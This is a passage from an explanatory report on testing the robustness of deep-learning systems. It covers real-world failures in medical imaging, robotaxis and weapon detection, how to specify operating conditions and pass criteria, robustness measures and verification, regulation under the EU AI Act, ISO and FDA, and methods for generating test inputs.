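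The recommendations were wrong for 5.5% of scans from the type of machine that supplied the training data, and for 46.6% of scans from another type. The researchers then retrained only the first network, adding 152 scans from the new machine, and the error rate on that machine fell to 3.4%. The second network was unchanged, so the fault must have been in the maps it received. The test on the new machine included only 116 patients, four of whom received wrong recommendations, so the true error rate could be more than twice as high.

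Most networks get somewhat worse on new data, though few get that much worse. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on data from outside the original source. On the outside data, 70 of them did worse, including 21 whose performance fell by at least 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues tested in Indiana would belong with those 21.

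Products already on the market can also fall short in hospitals. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Failure Mode Analysis of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Voter, Meram and colleagues (2021) tested Aidoc's product for detecting bleeding in CT scans of the head. They compared its answers with a specialist's on 3,605 consecutive emergency scans at their own hospital. It found 92.3% of the bleeds, but almost one in five of its alerts was false, which was worse than they expected from earlier studies.

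The product did worse on patients with previous brain surgery, and its accuracy also varied with the type and number of bleeds. The researchers measured statistical features of the images, such as texture, and found no significant difference between the scans on which the product and the specialist agreed and those on which they disagreed. A hospital could check the scans of patients with previous brain surgery more closely, but it could not use those measurements to decide which other scans to recheck.

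A network can also slow down a clinic without giving a wrong diagnosis. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. The system rejected 393 of the first 1,838 images (21%) because they were not good enough to grade. Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so their photographs were worse than the ones the developers had worked with. Refusing to grade a poor image is sensible, and a test of diagnostic accuracy would not count it as a mistake. But some patients had to travel to another clinic as a result, perhaps unnecessarily.

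### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Recall data cover a wider range of medical products, but in less detail. By November 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of these devices to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of authorisation.

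The researchers also found that recalls were concentrated among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation, meaning no test of the device on patients or their data. The FDA authorises many devices because they are similar to ones already on sale, often without requiring a new study of patients. More validation before release might have caught some of the faults that appeared within a year.

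The evidence for this is suggestive but only a correlation. Large listed companies accounted for most of the recalls, and they may differ from small ones in what they sell and how closely they monitor it. The FDA's list also includes devices that use other kinds of machine learning. Some are whole scanners with one AI function, and a company may recall a scanner for a fault unrelated to that function, so the total of 182 recalls, like the number of Waymo's reports, is not a count of model failures.

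### A false gun alert at a school

Model failures are also hard to tell from system failures in software that searches security video for weapons. Such detectors normally rely on deep networks. In October 2025, one made by Omnilert raised an alert over a crisp packet at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

According to the principal's letter to families, the school district's security staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. The principal nevertheless reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old student before they established that he was unarmed. Staff had correctly identified the false alert, but cancelling it did not stop the response. Fewer false alerts would make such events rarer, but the district could also have found this weakness by running a drill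 in which staff cancel an alert.

### Who found the failures

Waymo's reports record when its committees reviewed each event, but not always who noticed it first. Other people were sometimes in a position to notice, such as the couple Wilkins describes, whose robotaxi drove them through a construction zone in May with police in pursuit. The company's own monitoring also finds some failures. Waymo stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* that this monitoring detected a car that moved off before a school bus had retracted its stop arm.

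| Failure | Who found or reported it | Test that might have found it earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Driving into flood water | Waymo, which acted the same day | Simulated flood on a 40 mph road, with stopping as the pass criterion |
| Entering construction zones (spring) | Waymo's reviews; passengers also described one drive | Planned closures, with and without another hazard nearby |
| Entering closed lanes (autumn) | Waymo; California's regulator then intervened | Variations on the spring events |
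| Disobeying a police signal | Came to light through a collision | Officer hidden from view for a few seconds |
| Wrong advice from a new eye scanner | The developers, in a study | The same test, which they did run |
| False alerts for bleeding in the brain | Radiologists at a hospital using the product | Trial on the hospital's own scans before adoption |
| Rejected eye photographs | Researchers and nurses in the clinics | Photographs taken in the clinics' own lighting |
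| False gun alert | School security staff, then police | Everyday objects held like guns, and a drill for cancelled alerts |

The last column was written with hindsight. Hiding an officer behind a bus is an easy test to run once somebody has thought of it, but nobody can run every test of that kind. Several of these situations were easier to foresee, because road agencies announce closures in advance and a hospital knows which scanner it owns. In those cases, the developer or buyer could have written the test from information that somebody already had.

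## Setting the operating conditions and the pass criteria

Before a developer can turn such information into tests, somebody has to write down the conditions in which the system must operate, how common each one is, how severe it can become and how many failures are acceptable. Without this specification, a failure rate of 3%, like that of the classifier in the worked example, means little, because it depends on which images the company happened to collect.

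### Listing the conditions

The operating conditions are the range of places, weather, equipment, users and inputs for which the developer intends the system to work. Car and train makers call them the operational design domain. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is preparing a standard on the statistical testing of neural networks. The draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 (ISO, 2025), describes two ways to identify the conditions a network will face. A team can start from the intended use and break it down into conditions such as weather, lighting and road conditions, or it can start from field data, such as records of failures, and work back to conditions that nobody had listed. ISO recommends the first approach at the beginning of a project, which makes sense because there are no field data yet.

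*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) works through an example for automatic trains that must detect obstacles. The model starts with the things that can appear, such as tracks, signals, roads and vehicles. Each has attributes, such as the length, curvature and direction of a piece of track, and each attribute has a few classes. Choosing one class for every attribute gives an abstract test case, such as a red signal close to the track on a tight left-hand curve in light rain. The tester then picks exact distances and angles within those classes to get a scene that a simulator can run.

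How finely to divide the classes is a matter of judgement. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until the system is equally likely to fail on every sample in a class, but he admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources. Ten attributes with four classes each give about a million combinations (4¹⁰). With 1,000 labels, the company in the worked example could check fewer than one in a thousand of them.

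The list should also cover what happens outside the operating conditions. ISO gives the example of a recogniser for the German spoken in Germany, whose operating conditions include background noise but not Austrian German. Testing it on Austrian speakers doesn't oblige the developer to support them, but it shows buyers what to expect. In some products, the system should detect when it is outside its conditions and hand over to a person. The tester then measures how reliably it does this and how often it hands over without good reason. The eye clinics in Thailand could have used a limit on how often the system rejected photographs without good reason.

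### Giving the conditions probabilities

Wiesbrock uses a classifier of cats and dogs to explain why the list needs probabilities. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who collects 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, while one who collects 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there should expect 90.7%. Both testers labelled and calculated correctly, but their samples didn't match the mix of animals in Germany.

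The remedy is to weight each class by how often it occurs:

overall failure rate = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Here p is the share of use that falls into a class and r is the failure rate within it. Suppose that 9,000 of the company's 10,000 images come from daytime, with 180 failures, and 1,000 come from night, with 120 failures. The failure rates are 2% and 12%, and

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

A customer who uses the same classifier at night half of the time should expect 7%.

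Probabilities are harder to write down when conditions depend on each other, because a full table needs a probability for every combination. Wiesbrock records how common each class is on its own, which a weather service can often supply, and adds rules that link the classes. A program then calculates the probability of each combination. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, snow in warm weather would make up 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5% of the conditions, and a tester would prepare 350 of 10,000 images for something that never happens. A rule against snow in warm weather moves all the snow into the cold periods, so that it snows in one sixth of them, while the overall 30% and 5% stay the same.

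Other links are looser. Midday is usually warmer than early morning, but not always. In such cases the modeller draws a curve of typical temperature against time of day, and the program looks for combinations that keep both totals and stay as close to the curve as possible. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem. A setting called β controls how strict the link is. Before the program adjusts the totals, a class k steps away from the expected one receives a weight of

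e^(−βk²)

With β = 1, the neighbouring class gets 37% of the weight of the expected class, and a class two steps away gets 2%. With β = 0.1, they get 90% and 67%, so the link is weak.

The resulting probabilities are rough, but Wiesbrock reports that even rough ones did much better in experiments than combinatorial testing, which covers combinations regardless of how common they are. That is a good reason to use them for estimating a failure rate, but they are less helpful for finding rare dangers. If one image in 10,000 shows a flooded road, a representative sample of 1,000 will probably contain none. A tester has to add flood images deliberately and can then use the formula above to weight them correctly.

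An average can also hide a group for which the system is unsafe. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's system may miss at most one person in 100 million. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin and two in 100 million people with dark skin. If the groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the system misses people with dark skin at twice the permitted rate. The limit therefore has to apply separately to each group and each operating condition. With a limit of 5%, the company's classifier would pass on its average of 3% but fail at night.

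### From a condition to a perturbation with a limit

Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to photograph, so the tester imitates them by changing existing images. Each change, or perturbation, needs a limit. Research benchmarks often number the severities from 1 to 5, but a tester can't tell from such a number whether the product will ever meet severity 4. The tester can often use the operating conditions to set a limit in physical units instead.

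Fog, for example, reduces the contrast of a distant object. How much depends on the object's distance d and the visibility V, which is roughly the distance at which a dark object fades into the background:

remaining contrast ≈ e^(−3d/V)

If the system must work whenever visibility is at least 100 metres, the test should extend to fog that reduces visibility to 100 metres. In that fog, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of the original contrast. Results in thicker fog are useful, but they don't count towards this criterion.

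For motion blur, the length of the smear in pixels is about

blur = focal length × sideways speed × exposure time / distance

with the focal length in pixels. Take a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an exposure of a hundredth of a second, and a cyclist 10 metres away who crosses the view at 10 metres per second. The blur is 10 pixels. A different camera would have a different limit, so the developer has to revisit the list when the hardware changes.

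A perturbation must also leave the correct answer unchanged. If simulated fog hides a pedestrian from people too, the original label no longer describes what anyone can see in the image.

ISO's draft requires testers to measure each perturbation separately where possible, and to test "meaningful combinations". The probabilities help testers decide which combinations are meaningful. If drivers slow down in thick fog, the thickest fog and the longest blur will rarely occur together, so testers can focus on moderate levels of both.

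The limits set for attacks depend on what an attacker can do, not on the weather. By convention, researchers commonly let the attacker change each pixel by up to 1/255 or 8/255 of its range, so that people barely notice. This fits someone who uploads a file to a website, since they can alter every pixel slightly, but an attacker at the roadside is more likely to put a sticker on a sign, which changes a few pixels a lot. A network that withstands the first attack may still fail under the second.

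### Three ways to measure robustness

After setting limits on the perturbations, the tester needs a measure of robustness. Three measures are common, and they can give very different results for the same network. In the formulas below, f(x) is the network's answer for the input x, and x′ is a changed version of x.

Worst-case robustness requires the same answer for every input within a distance ε of x:

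f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is often measured as the largest change to any pixel value. A system fails if there is even one exception, however unlikely it is to occur by chance, so this test suits systems that somebody may attack.

Average accuracy over a fixed set of M corruptions and N images is

average accuracy = (1 / MN) × Σ [f(c(x)) = label of x]

The sum runs over every corruption c and every image x, and the bracket is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. ImageNet-C follows this approach. Networks are easy to compare on it because everybody uses the same set, but it gives corruptions that are rare in use as much weight as common ones.

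Probabilistic robustness allows a few exceptions:

Pr[f(x′) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − κ

Here x′ comes from a stated distribution of random changes, and κ is the largest share of those changes that the developer will allow to alter the answer. With κ = 0.01, at least 99% of the changes must leave the answer as it was. This measure suits accidental disturbances, for which Zhao considers it enough to keep the risk below a limit. The result depends on how well the distribution matches the disturbances the system will meet in use.

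Both the worst-case and the probabilistic formula compare the network's new answer with its old one, so a network that consistently calls a dog a bear would pass. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores probabilistic robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. The paper reports that an earlier study's code appears to have included misclassified images too.

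*PRBench* compares 229 trained networks. The table below shows two of its versions of ResNet-18, a fairly small classifier, one trained ordinarily and one hardened by adversarial training. Both were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Every score is a share of all test images, so a wrong answer on the clean image always counts as a failure. The benchmark includes three kinds of random noise at four strengths, and the average over these 12 settings serves the same purpose as a separate set of corruptions, which it lacks.

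| Measure | Ordinary training, % | Adversarial training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.9 | 83.8 |
| Worst case, under a strong attack | 0.0 | 46.3 |
| Average over 12 noise settings | 58.9 | 80.5 |
| Probabilistic, faint noise, κ = 0.01 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The ordinary network's robustness is thus 0% under attack, 59% on average, or 85% by the probabilistic score. The attack succeeds on practically every image, but the effects of faint random noise, which changes each pixel value by at most 3% of its range, mostly cancel out. The average is lower than the probabilistic score mainly because it includes stronger noise. At four times the strength of the faint noise, the network keeps only 47% of its correct answers if all changes within the limit are equally likely, and 31% if the noise follows a bell curve. A probabilistic score is therefore of little use unless the tester also reports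 the strength and shape of the noise.

Which network is better also depends on the measure. The ordinary network makes fewer mistakes on clean images and under faint noise, but the adversarially trained one is far better under strong noise or attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", although they also report that it lowers accuracy on clean images. Their conclusion is based on scores for only the images that each network classifies correctly before they are altered. Over all images, the adversarially trained network's extra mistakes outweigh its gain when the noise is faint, so a buyer who expects only faint noise and no attackers should prefer the ordinary network.

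### Proving that no exception exists

An attack can only prove that a network is not robust. The 46.3% in the table is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images counted as robust. Formal verification instead tries to prove that no harmful change exists within the allowed limit.

A verifier is a program that takes the network, a permitted range for each input and a condition on the output. It calculates the range of outputs the network could produce, rather than trying inputs one at a time. If one input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that doubles the first and subtracts the second must give a number between 0.5 and 1.1. The verifier carries such ranges through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network classifies every image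 within the permitted ranges as "dog".

The ranges become too wide as they pass through the layers. Suppose two units both pass on the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Their difference is always zero, but a calculation that treats them separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better verifiers keep track of how the values depend on each other. If the ranges are still too wide, these verifiers split the problem into smaller cases and check each one. The number of cases can double with each split, so a proof for a large network may take far too long.

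*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this year's attempts to verify networks ranging from 100 adjustable numbers to 138 million. Some of the tasks for the largest network involve changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers, a design common in current image models, had only two or three layers and about 70,000 adjustable numbers, because the team that proposed them had shrunk them to make them easier to verify. A model with a billion adjustable numbers is more than ten thousand times larger. These small transformers classify about 60% of clean images correctly, and the verifier has 100 seconds per image to decide whether any change of up to 1/255 per pixel alters the answer.

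The number of inputs matters as well as the size of the network. One task involves networks with up to 68 million adjustable numbers but only five inputs, which describe the distance to a vehicle and its surroundings. One part of the network turns these inputs into a camera image, and the verifier checks whether another part estimates the distance correctly. A proof that it does covers a whole family of scenes, but only scenes that the network can generate.

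Verification is most useful for small networks whose inputs have a clear meaning. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. An engineer can state that the estimate must lie in a certain range whenever the readings lie in certain ranges, and a verifier can check this for every combination of readings in those ranges. Nobody can write a comparable formula for every picture of a pedestrian in fog, so a proof about an image classifier usually covers small changes to one photograph that a person has already labelled.

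Even a correct proof may not hold in practice, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while computers round their results. An answer very close to the boundary between two classes can therefore change with the software or hardware. ISO's draft recommends new statistical tests when a developer moves a network to hardware with different arithmetic.

### Choosing a pass mark

The pass mark for a network should follow from what the whole product may do. Suppose that a car may miss at most one pedestrian in 30,000, and that it misses one only if the network fails in three frames in a row. If the network fails on 3% of frames and the failures are independent, the chance of three in a row is

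0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.000027

or about one in 37,000, and the car passes. But low sun may well spoil all three frames. In the extreme case where the frames always fail together, the car misses 3% of pedestrians, which is about a thousand times worse. A developer therefore can't derive the limit for single frames without measuring how often failures occur together.

The measured failure rate and its limit also have to be in the same units. Zhao notes that engineers usually state failures per hour for equipment that runs continuously and failures per demand for equipment that responds to a signal, such as an emergency shutdown system. A classifier's failure rate is per image, so comparing it with an hourly limit requires the number of images per hour. Zhao lists the choice of an acceptable threshold as an open research question.

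ISO's draft requires developers to set the threshold before the assessment and to justify it in writing. The threshold can be a maximum share of failed tests, a maximum probability of failure or a maximum drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions. A maximum drop can mislead on its own, so the developer should also set a minimum accuracy. In the *PRBench* example, faint noise lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points and the adversarially trained network's by about 0.3. With a limit of one point, only the adversarially trained network would pass, even though it makes more mistakes than the ordinary one with and without the noise.

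For an outdoor camera, part of the finished document might look like this, with invented figures:

| Condition | Share of use | Limit | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 90% | Sun at least 10° above the horizon | At most 2% of answers wrong |
| Night | 10% | Street lighting on | At most 5% wrong |
| Fog, day or night | 2% | Visibility of at least 100 m | At most 5% wrong |
| Thicker fog | Outside the conditions | Any visibility below 100 m | Camera reports poor visibility in at least 99% of images |

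The tester calculates separately, as part of estimating failure rates, how many images are needed to show that a rate is below such a limit.

### What law and standards require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, but sets no number for that level. The Act's *Recital 74* ties it to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Developers must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and, under Article 13, describe the robustness for which they have tested it.

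Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in one paragraph and attempts to manipulate the system, including with adversarial examples, in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions to performance. A probabilistic measure seems the natural evidence for the paragraph on errors, and a worst-case measure for the one on attacks, although the Act prescribes neither.

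These rules don't apply yet. The general start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their developers significantly change the design. Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules for AI in those sectors.

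ISO's series on neural network robustness is more specific about methods. The first part, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 (ISO, 2021), gives an overview of existing techniques, and the second (ISO, 2023) explains how to choose and apply formal methods. The third part, a draft on statistical methods, was still listed as under development in mid-2026, although ISO had closed the vote among its members. The draft explains when developers should set a threshold and what to consider, but leaves the value to them.

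Two further ISO documents concern road vehicles. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when no part has broken, such as those caused by a camera that performs poorly in low sun. It addresses problems like that of the Waymo car that detected flood water and kept going. Developers look for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, try to identify unknown hazardous scenarios, and reduce the risk from both known and unknown ones. They must set criteria for acceptable risk and targets for the tests, but they choose the figures. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach to AI components, including their training data and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full international standard. It also leaves performance limits to the developer.

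The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers test on data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and that they report the uncertainty of the results. It also recommends breaking down results by characteristics such as age, sex and imaging equipment. A breakdown by equipment would have exposed the problem with the second type of eye scanner. FDA guidance is not legally binding and sets no general accuracy limit, so the agency assesses the evidence for each device. It has separate guidance on planned updates.

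In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it proposed in response to the AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

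| Document | Status | Who sets the limit for the network |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developer, at an "appropriate level" |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 and 2 | Published in 2021 and 2023 | Developer |
| ISO/IEC 24029, part 3 | Draft | Developer, before the assessment |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2022 and 2024 | Developer |
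| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | Draft published in January 2025 | Manufacturer, subject to FDA review |
| EASA specifications for AI | Proposal published in November 2025 | Depends on the final rules |

Some safety standards and guidance set numerical failure limits for whole systems. European guidance for large aeroplanes accepts a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety equipment, allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at its strictest level. An engineer who puts a network into such equipment has to work out what these limits mean for the network.

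### Should the rules fix a number?

Fixed limits would make it harder for developers to choose a threshold that their product already meets. Buyers could compare products, and small companies would know what to aim for without paying for lengthy legal advice. An "appropriate level" is also difficult to enforce, because if a regulator and a developer disagree about whether 3% is appropriate, neither can point to a figure in Article 15.

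The objections are mostly practical. A single number for all uses would be too strict for a photo album and too lax for a train. It would also need a stated measure and distribution of conditions, because the same ResNet-18 scores anywhere from 0% to 85% depending on both. A rule that required high worst-case robustness from every image classifier would push developers towards adversarial training, which in the *PRBench* example raises the error rate on clean images from 5% to 16%. Networks also improve so quickly that a limit based on today's best results could be easy to meet in two years.

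These objections apply mainly to limits on the network, and much less to limits on injuries or dangerous failures of the whole product, because those limits don't depend on how the product works or how advanced the technology is. It therefore makes most sense for regulators to set the tolerable rate of dangerous failures, as they already do for aircraft, and for developers to derive the network's limit from that rate and publish the calculation before they test.

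The regulator would still have to examine the operating conditions. The company in the worked example could meet a limit of 2% without changing the network, by declaring that its classifier is for daytime use only. That would make customers safer only if the product stopped working after dark.

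## Producing test inputs and judging the outputs

With a specification like the one for the outdoor camera, a tester knows which inputs to look for. The camera captures daylight images every day, but fog that cuts visibility to 100 metres may occur on only a few mornings a year. The tester can wait for it, add artificial fog to existing images, or build a foggy scene in a simulator. With any of these methods, a person or a program still has to decide whether each output is right.

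### Five sources of inputs

| Source | Main cost | Realism | Failures it tends to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data from use | Labels | Highest | Common failures in ordinary conditions |
| Synthetic corruptions | Low, because an altered image keeps its label | Moderate | Sensitivity to weather, camera faults and compression |
| Adversarial search | Computing time, and usually access to the weights | Low, unless the search allows only realistic changes | Weak points very close to an ordinary input |
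| Generative models | Checking that the images still show what they should | Often convincing | Failures in unusual scenes, such as a familiar road in snow |
| Simulated scenarios | Building the simulator and comparing it with reality | Better for movement than for appearance | System failures that develop over several seconds |

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) limited its adversarial search to changes that a camera might produce, instead of using invisible noise. In one version the program could only make the whole picture lighter or darker, and in others it could only add black rectangles, which imitate an obstructed or dirty lens. One steering network correctly turned left on a road picture, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. A tester who tries five fixed levels of brightness can miss such a failure if it occurs only between two of them.

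Generative models can change more than an image's brightness. Guo, Tao and colleagues' (2025) survey of 89 papers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, describes TACTIC, which uses an image-translation model to give road pictures different weather and lighting. A search program then looks for the versions that change the steering most. The generator may also change the content, however. If it covers a stop sign with snow, the original label is wrong, and the tester records a failure when the network correctly finds no sign.

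Guo and colleagues report that in 2023 Riccio and a colleague used both people and automatic checks to assess the output of several input generators. The generators usually produced valid images, but the images often no longer matched their labels. The automatic results mostly matched people's judgments, though the checks worked less well on complex images. It therefore makes sense to have people look at a sample of the altered images before counting failures.

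Counting failures can also mislead even when all the labels are right. A program that finds one failing image can produce hundreds more by changing a few pixels. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which existing generators produced many redundant failures from a few kinds of change. A report of 500 failures means little unless the tester also states how many starting images and kinds of change produced them.

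### Simulated scenarios for whole systems

To test whether a car would brake in time, a tester needs a scenario rather than a single image. The scenario specifies where the car, the pedestrians and the other vehicles start and how they can move. A simulator then runs the whole driving system step by step and records every position, so a simple rule can detect a collision without anyone labeling the data.

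Most scenarios end safely, so testers need a way to find the dangerous ones. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes CureFuzz, a program that makes small changes to a collection of scenarios and runs the changed versions. It more often picks scenarios that seem likely to cause a crash or that differ from those it has already run.

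To measure how unfamiliar a scenario is, CureFuzz uses two small networks. The first, T, has random weights that never change. The second, P, learns to imitate T on every situation that comes up during the search. For a situation s, the score is

unfamiliarity(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

P has been trained on many examples of common situations, so its output is close to T's and the score is low. On a new kind of situation, the two outputs differ more and the score is higher. CureFuzz averages the scores over all the steps of a scenario. Without such a measure, the program might find one crash and then keep producing slight variations of it, such as moving the pedestrian a few centimetres to the left.

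He and colleagues tested CureFuzz on systems for driving, aircraft collision avoidance and video games. It found more crashes, and more distinct types of crash, than the best earlier method. When they retrained the systems on the crashes and ran CureFuzz again, it found 73% fewer faults. That is a useful improvement, but the second search used the same simulator and method as the first, so the result doesn't show how much safer the systems would be anywhere else. The share of crashes in such a search also doesn't measure how often the systems would fail in normal use, because CureFuzz deliberately searches for situations that cause crashes.

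A simulator can be wrong about appearance, physics or behaviour. Its rendered pedestrians may lack the texture of real clothing, its tyres may grip a wet road too well, and its drivers may never zigzag across a motorway to hold back traffic. Such errors can make a network fail on a rendered pedestrian when it would recognise a real one, or let it pass every simulated test because the simulator leaves out the glare that would make it fail. *Mind the Gap!* compared a small physical car with a digital copy of it and found that only some test results carried over to the physical car.

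Testers can measure this gap on a closed track. They might repeat 20 scenarios that the system failed in simulation and 20 that it passed. If the system also fails 18 of the first group on the track, the simulated failures are mostly genuine. If it fails six of the second group, the simulator misses too many failures, and a long list of simulated passes is weak evidence of safety. Testers would not discover this second problem if they repeated only the simulated failures.

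### Too many combinations

Synthetic corruptions are the cheapest way to test conditions that rarely occur, but their number grows quickly when they can occur together. Suppose the tester has ten perturbations, each at five strengths. The numbers of tests with one, two and three perturbations are

10 × 5 = 50

C(10, 2) × 5² = 45 × 25 = 1,125

C(10, 3) × 5³ = 120 × 125 = 15,000

If absence counts as a sixth level, the number of all possible combinations is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million.

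With 1,000 labelled images and a network that takes a hundredth of a second per image, the single tests and pairs take a little over three hours. The triples take another 42 hours, which is still practical. All 60 million combinations would take about 19 years. The altered images need no new labels as long as they still show their subjects, so the limit is computing time.

The order of the changes can matter too, because blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. Arif and colleagues calculate that the 216 combinations of three perturbations become 916 if order counts. For a camera, the tester can usually work out the order from physics. Fog lies between the camera and the object, motion blurs the picture during the exposure, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last.

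Software testers have a standard way to handle such numbers: a covering array, which is a short list of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. Ten perturbations with six levels each have 45 × 36 = 1,620 pairs of settings. Each test sets all ten perturbations and so covers 45 pairs. Thus 36 tests might be enough, although the minimum is usually somewhat higher.

The method works well for software options, where most faults involve only one or two settings, but less well for images. If the six levels appear equally often, a typical test applies about eight distortions at once, which may make the image unrecognisable to a person. The tester can limit each test to at most three distortions, but the list of tests then becomes much longer.

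### Predicting combinations from pairs

Arif and colleagues' program, TestifAI, runs the simpler tests and predicts the results of the rest. It learns from pairs of distortions how they interact, so it doesn't have to assume that they act independently.

The tester chooses the perturbations and their strengths. TestifAI then runs the network on clean images and on images altered by each perturbation alone and by each pair of perturbations. It tests the images in batches of 100 and moves on to the next test when successive batches give nearly the same accuracy. Each image adds a row such as "blur 2, contrast 4, zoom 0, correct" to a table.

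The program trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on this table. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blur is above 2, that leads to an estimated chance of a correct answer. The forest averages the trees' estimates. The tester can ask for the expected accuracy under any combination or a whole range, such as all cases in which blur is above 2 and zoom is at least 3.

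Arif and colleagues tested TestifAI on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs, objects in road scenes and pairs of written questions. For each task, they measured accuracy under all 216 combinations of three perturbations. TestifAI learned from 91 of the combinations and predicted the accuracy for the other 125, and they compared these predictions with the measurements.

More than 90% of TestifAI's estimates were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy. This slightly overstates how well the method predicts, because it includes the 91 combinations that TestifAI had already measured. A harder test is the 27 combinations in which all three perturbations have a strength of at least 3, none of which were in the training table. For these, the estimated average was off by up to 10.9 points, depending on the task.

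This is probably because a random forest can only average the results it was trained on. It cannot predict an accuracy below that of the worst pair, so its estimate will be too high if three distortions together do more harm than any two. Arif and colleagues found that adding a modest number of measured triples improved the predictions.

Leaving out the 125 triples saved 58% of the network runs, and stopping early raised the saving to between 62% and 83% on the image tasks. On one task, the full set of combinations took 47.3 hours. The possible saving is larger with four perturbations, because only 171 of the 1,296 combinations are singles, pairs or the clean test.

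An error of ten points is too large to determine whether a camera meets a limit of 5% wrong answers. The predictions are more useful for choosing which of the 15,000 triples to run first. They would be little more than guesses for ten perturbations at once, since the experiments combined at most four.

Some predicted failures will also involve images that no camera would produce. Arif and colleagues used a statistical score for how far the altered images differ from the originals, and TestifAI could also predict this score. But on some tasks, some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not, so a person still has to set the cut-off.

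### Checking an answer against a second answer

A tester can reuse an image's label for an altered version only if the original has been labelled. The company's 10,000 unlabelled images need another kind of oracle, such as a metamorphic relation, which specifies how the output should respond to a known change in the input. If slightly brightening a photograph changes the network's answer from "dog" to "bear", the tester knows that at least one answer is wrong, even without knowing what the photograph shows.

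The expected response can also be a change. If the tester mirrors a picture of an empty road, a steering network should turn by the same angle in the opposite direction:

angle(mirrored picture) = −angle(original picture)

Networks that produce numbers rarely satisfy such an equation exactly, so the tester has to allow some tolerance. Guo and colleagues describe the rule in DeepTest, a 2018 method for testing steering networks on altered road pictures:

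(error on the altered picture)² ≤ λ × (mean squared error on the original pictures)

The errors are differences from a human driver's recorded steering. If the network is typically 2 degrees off on the originals, the mean squared error is 4. With λ = 4, the limit is 16, and the test raises an alarm when the network is more than 4 degrees off. A smaller λ catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

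Some false alarms occur because the relation itself is wrong, and no choice of λ removes them. Suppose the tester shifts the road picture sideways by 50 pixels and expects the steering to stay the same. The shifted picture looks like the view from a car that has drifted out of its lane, so a good network steers back towards the middle and the test reports a failure.

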